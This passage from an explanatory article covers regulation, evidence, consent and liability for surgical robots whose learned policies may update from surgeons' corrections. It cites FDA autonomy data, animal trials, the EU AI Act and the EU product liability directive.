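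These duties did not yet apply to medical devices in late 2026. The Act originally set 2 August 2027 as the start date for AI in products such as medical devices, and in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing it to August 2028. Companies designing a learning robot now will probably still have to comply by the time they sell it. The Medical Device Regulation applies in the meantime.

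### What has reached patients

The robots in hospitals today are much less autonomous than the ones these rules anticipate. Researchers grade surgical autonomy from Level 0, where the robot does nothing by itself, to Level 5, where it needs no human. Shahid and colleagues cite a review of 49 surgical robots that the FDA cleared between 2015 and 2023. It placed 86% at Level 1, where the robot assists a surgeon who stays in control, three robots (6%) at Level 3, and none at Level 4 or 5. The total has since grown, and more than 50 robotic systems now have marketing authorisation, according to *FDA robotic medical device workshop focuses on safety and promise*, a report on the December workshop by RAPS, a society of regulatory professionals.

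A robot can be highly autonomous without learning. AquaBeam, which removes prostate tissue with a jet of water, is at Level 2 because it carries out a plan the surgeon has drawn up. If the surgeon changes the plan, the robot cuts differently but follows the new plan in the same way. In a set of slides, an FDA official counts insulin pumps that adjust their own dose as autonomous, and a pump can make those adjustments with a fixed formula.

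No surgical, ultrasound or catheter robot on the market appears to have permission to retrain its policy while treating a patient. This is unsurprising, since Shahid and colleagues found no RL policy that had acted autonomously in a living person. Surgeons' organisations see the regulations as part of the obstacle. SAGES, an American society of endoscopic surgeons, argues in a white paper (2025) that the existing device classes were designed for devices with fixed functions.

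Using a learned policy, the bronchoscopy robot navigated the airways of a live, breathing pig about as well as an expert, after reaching every planned target in the phantom. In lungs from three dead pigs, it maintained 80% success as far as the eighth branching of the airways, but failed when dirt or bubbles covered the lens. The live test used only one pig, and the robot had learned from expert demonstrations beforehand. An expert watched the phantom trials throughout, but a wrong turn ended the run, so the robot could not benefit from a correction.

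Nelson, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Open-H-Embodiment*, cite earlier work in which robots used learned skills to hold back tissue and pack gauze in a living body. They describe current models as fragile when a procedure differs from their training data. To address this, they propose collecting more data in advance, and they assembled 780 hours of robot recordings from more than 50 institutions. A model trained on this collection completed an entire suturing test in 25% of trials, while the other models in the comparison never completed it. On a 29-step suturing sequence on animal tissue outside the body, it succeeded at 64% of the steps on average.

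With those results, a surgeon would still have many errors to correct, but an hour of corrected surgery would add only about 0.1% to the collection. This is another reason to expect progress from updating the policy between procedures with pooled data rather than from learning during a single operation. The recordings already include complete clinical procedures, so collecting data from real operations is feasible.

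Pressure for more autonomy may come from stroke treatment. Medmarc reports that ARPA-H, a US government research agency, will spend up to $175.3 million over five years on robots, including autonomous systems for treating strokes inside blood vessels. A learned policy could matter most in a hospital with no specialist, but that hospital would also lack the person best able to correct it.

Companies will need to know what evidence from phantoms and animals regulators will accept before any of these robots can learn on patients. Industry and patient groups asked the FDA to address questions about animal testing and simulation in its draft guidance on surgical robots, according to RAPS's *Key groups ask FDA for limits, flexibility in robotic surgery device guidance*.

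### Consent, and a correction that was wrong

Consent to robotic surgery does not clearly include consent to let the robot experiment. The surgeon should at least explain that the policy may change during the operation, what limits apply to those changes, and that a tested version will remain available. A patient might reasonably let the robot learn the surgeon's preferred camera distance but not how hard to pull on an artery.

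Consent forms would need to cover keeping the corrections for later patients as a separate item, because the patient whose treatment produced them gets no benefit from it. Withdrawing consent is also difficult after training. A hospital can delete a recording, but removing its influence on the policy may mean retraining from an older version.

In both the US and the EU, testing a device on patients before it reaches the market generally requires ethical review and informed consent. The requirements are less clear when a company tests an update under an approved change control plan. When a member of an ethics board asked about this at the webinar, Aneesh Deoras of the FDA said that it depends on the device and the data. He thought that most such studies would not pose a significant risk, and that a change risky enough to need the FDA's permission for a trial would probably be too significant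 for such a plan. By that reasoning, a plan could cover a new camera preference much more easily than a policy that updates itself while steering a wire towards the brain.

Responsibility is easiest to assign when a correction harms the patient immediately. If a surgeon takes over and pushes an instrument through a vessel wall, the case resembles any other surgical injury, unless the robot made the takeover necessary or obscured what was happening. Responsibility is harder to assign when the policy learns from the correction and causes the harm ten minutes later, because the surgeon supplied the bad example and the manufacturer chose a learning rule that treated it as correct.

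Suppose a surgeon corrects the robot by pulling harder on one patient's stiff tissue. The policy learns to pull harder, and the next week it tears the fragile tissue of another surgeon's patient. The first surgeon did nothing wrong, because the correction was right for the patient being treated. The second surgeon was supervising the robot but may not have known that the policy had changed. The strongest case is probably against whoever decided to generalise from the correction and release the updated policy, usually the manufacturer, or the hospital if it did the retraining itself.

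A European Union product liability directive, which member states must put into effect by 9 December 2026, requires courts to consider a product's ability to keep learning after sale when judging whether it is defective. Injured people do not have to prove negligence, and a manufacturer cannot avoid liability by showing that a defect arose after sale if it came from a software update under the manufacturer's control. The directive covers products that reach the market after that date, so robots already in hospitals remain under the older rules.

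To settle a case, investigators would need records of which version of the policy was in control, what it observed, who corrected it and when, how the correction changed it, and whether the new version passed its test. They can rerun a fixed policy to see whether it repeats the mistake, but they can do this with a policy that updated ten times in an hour only if the system saved every version.
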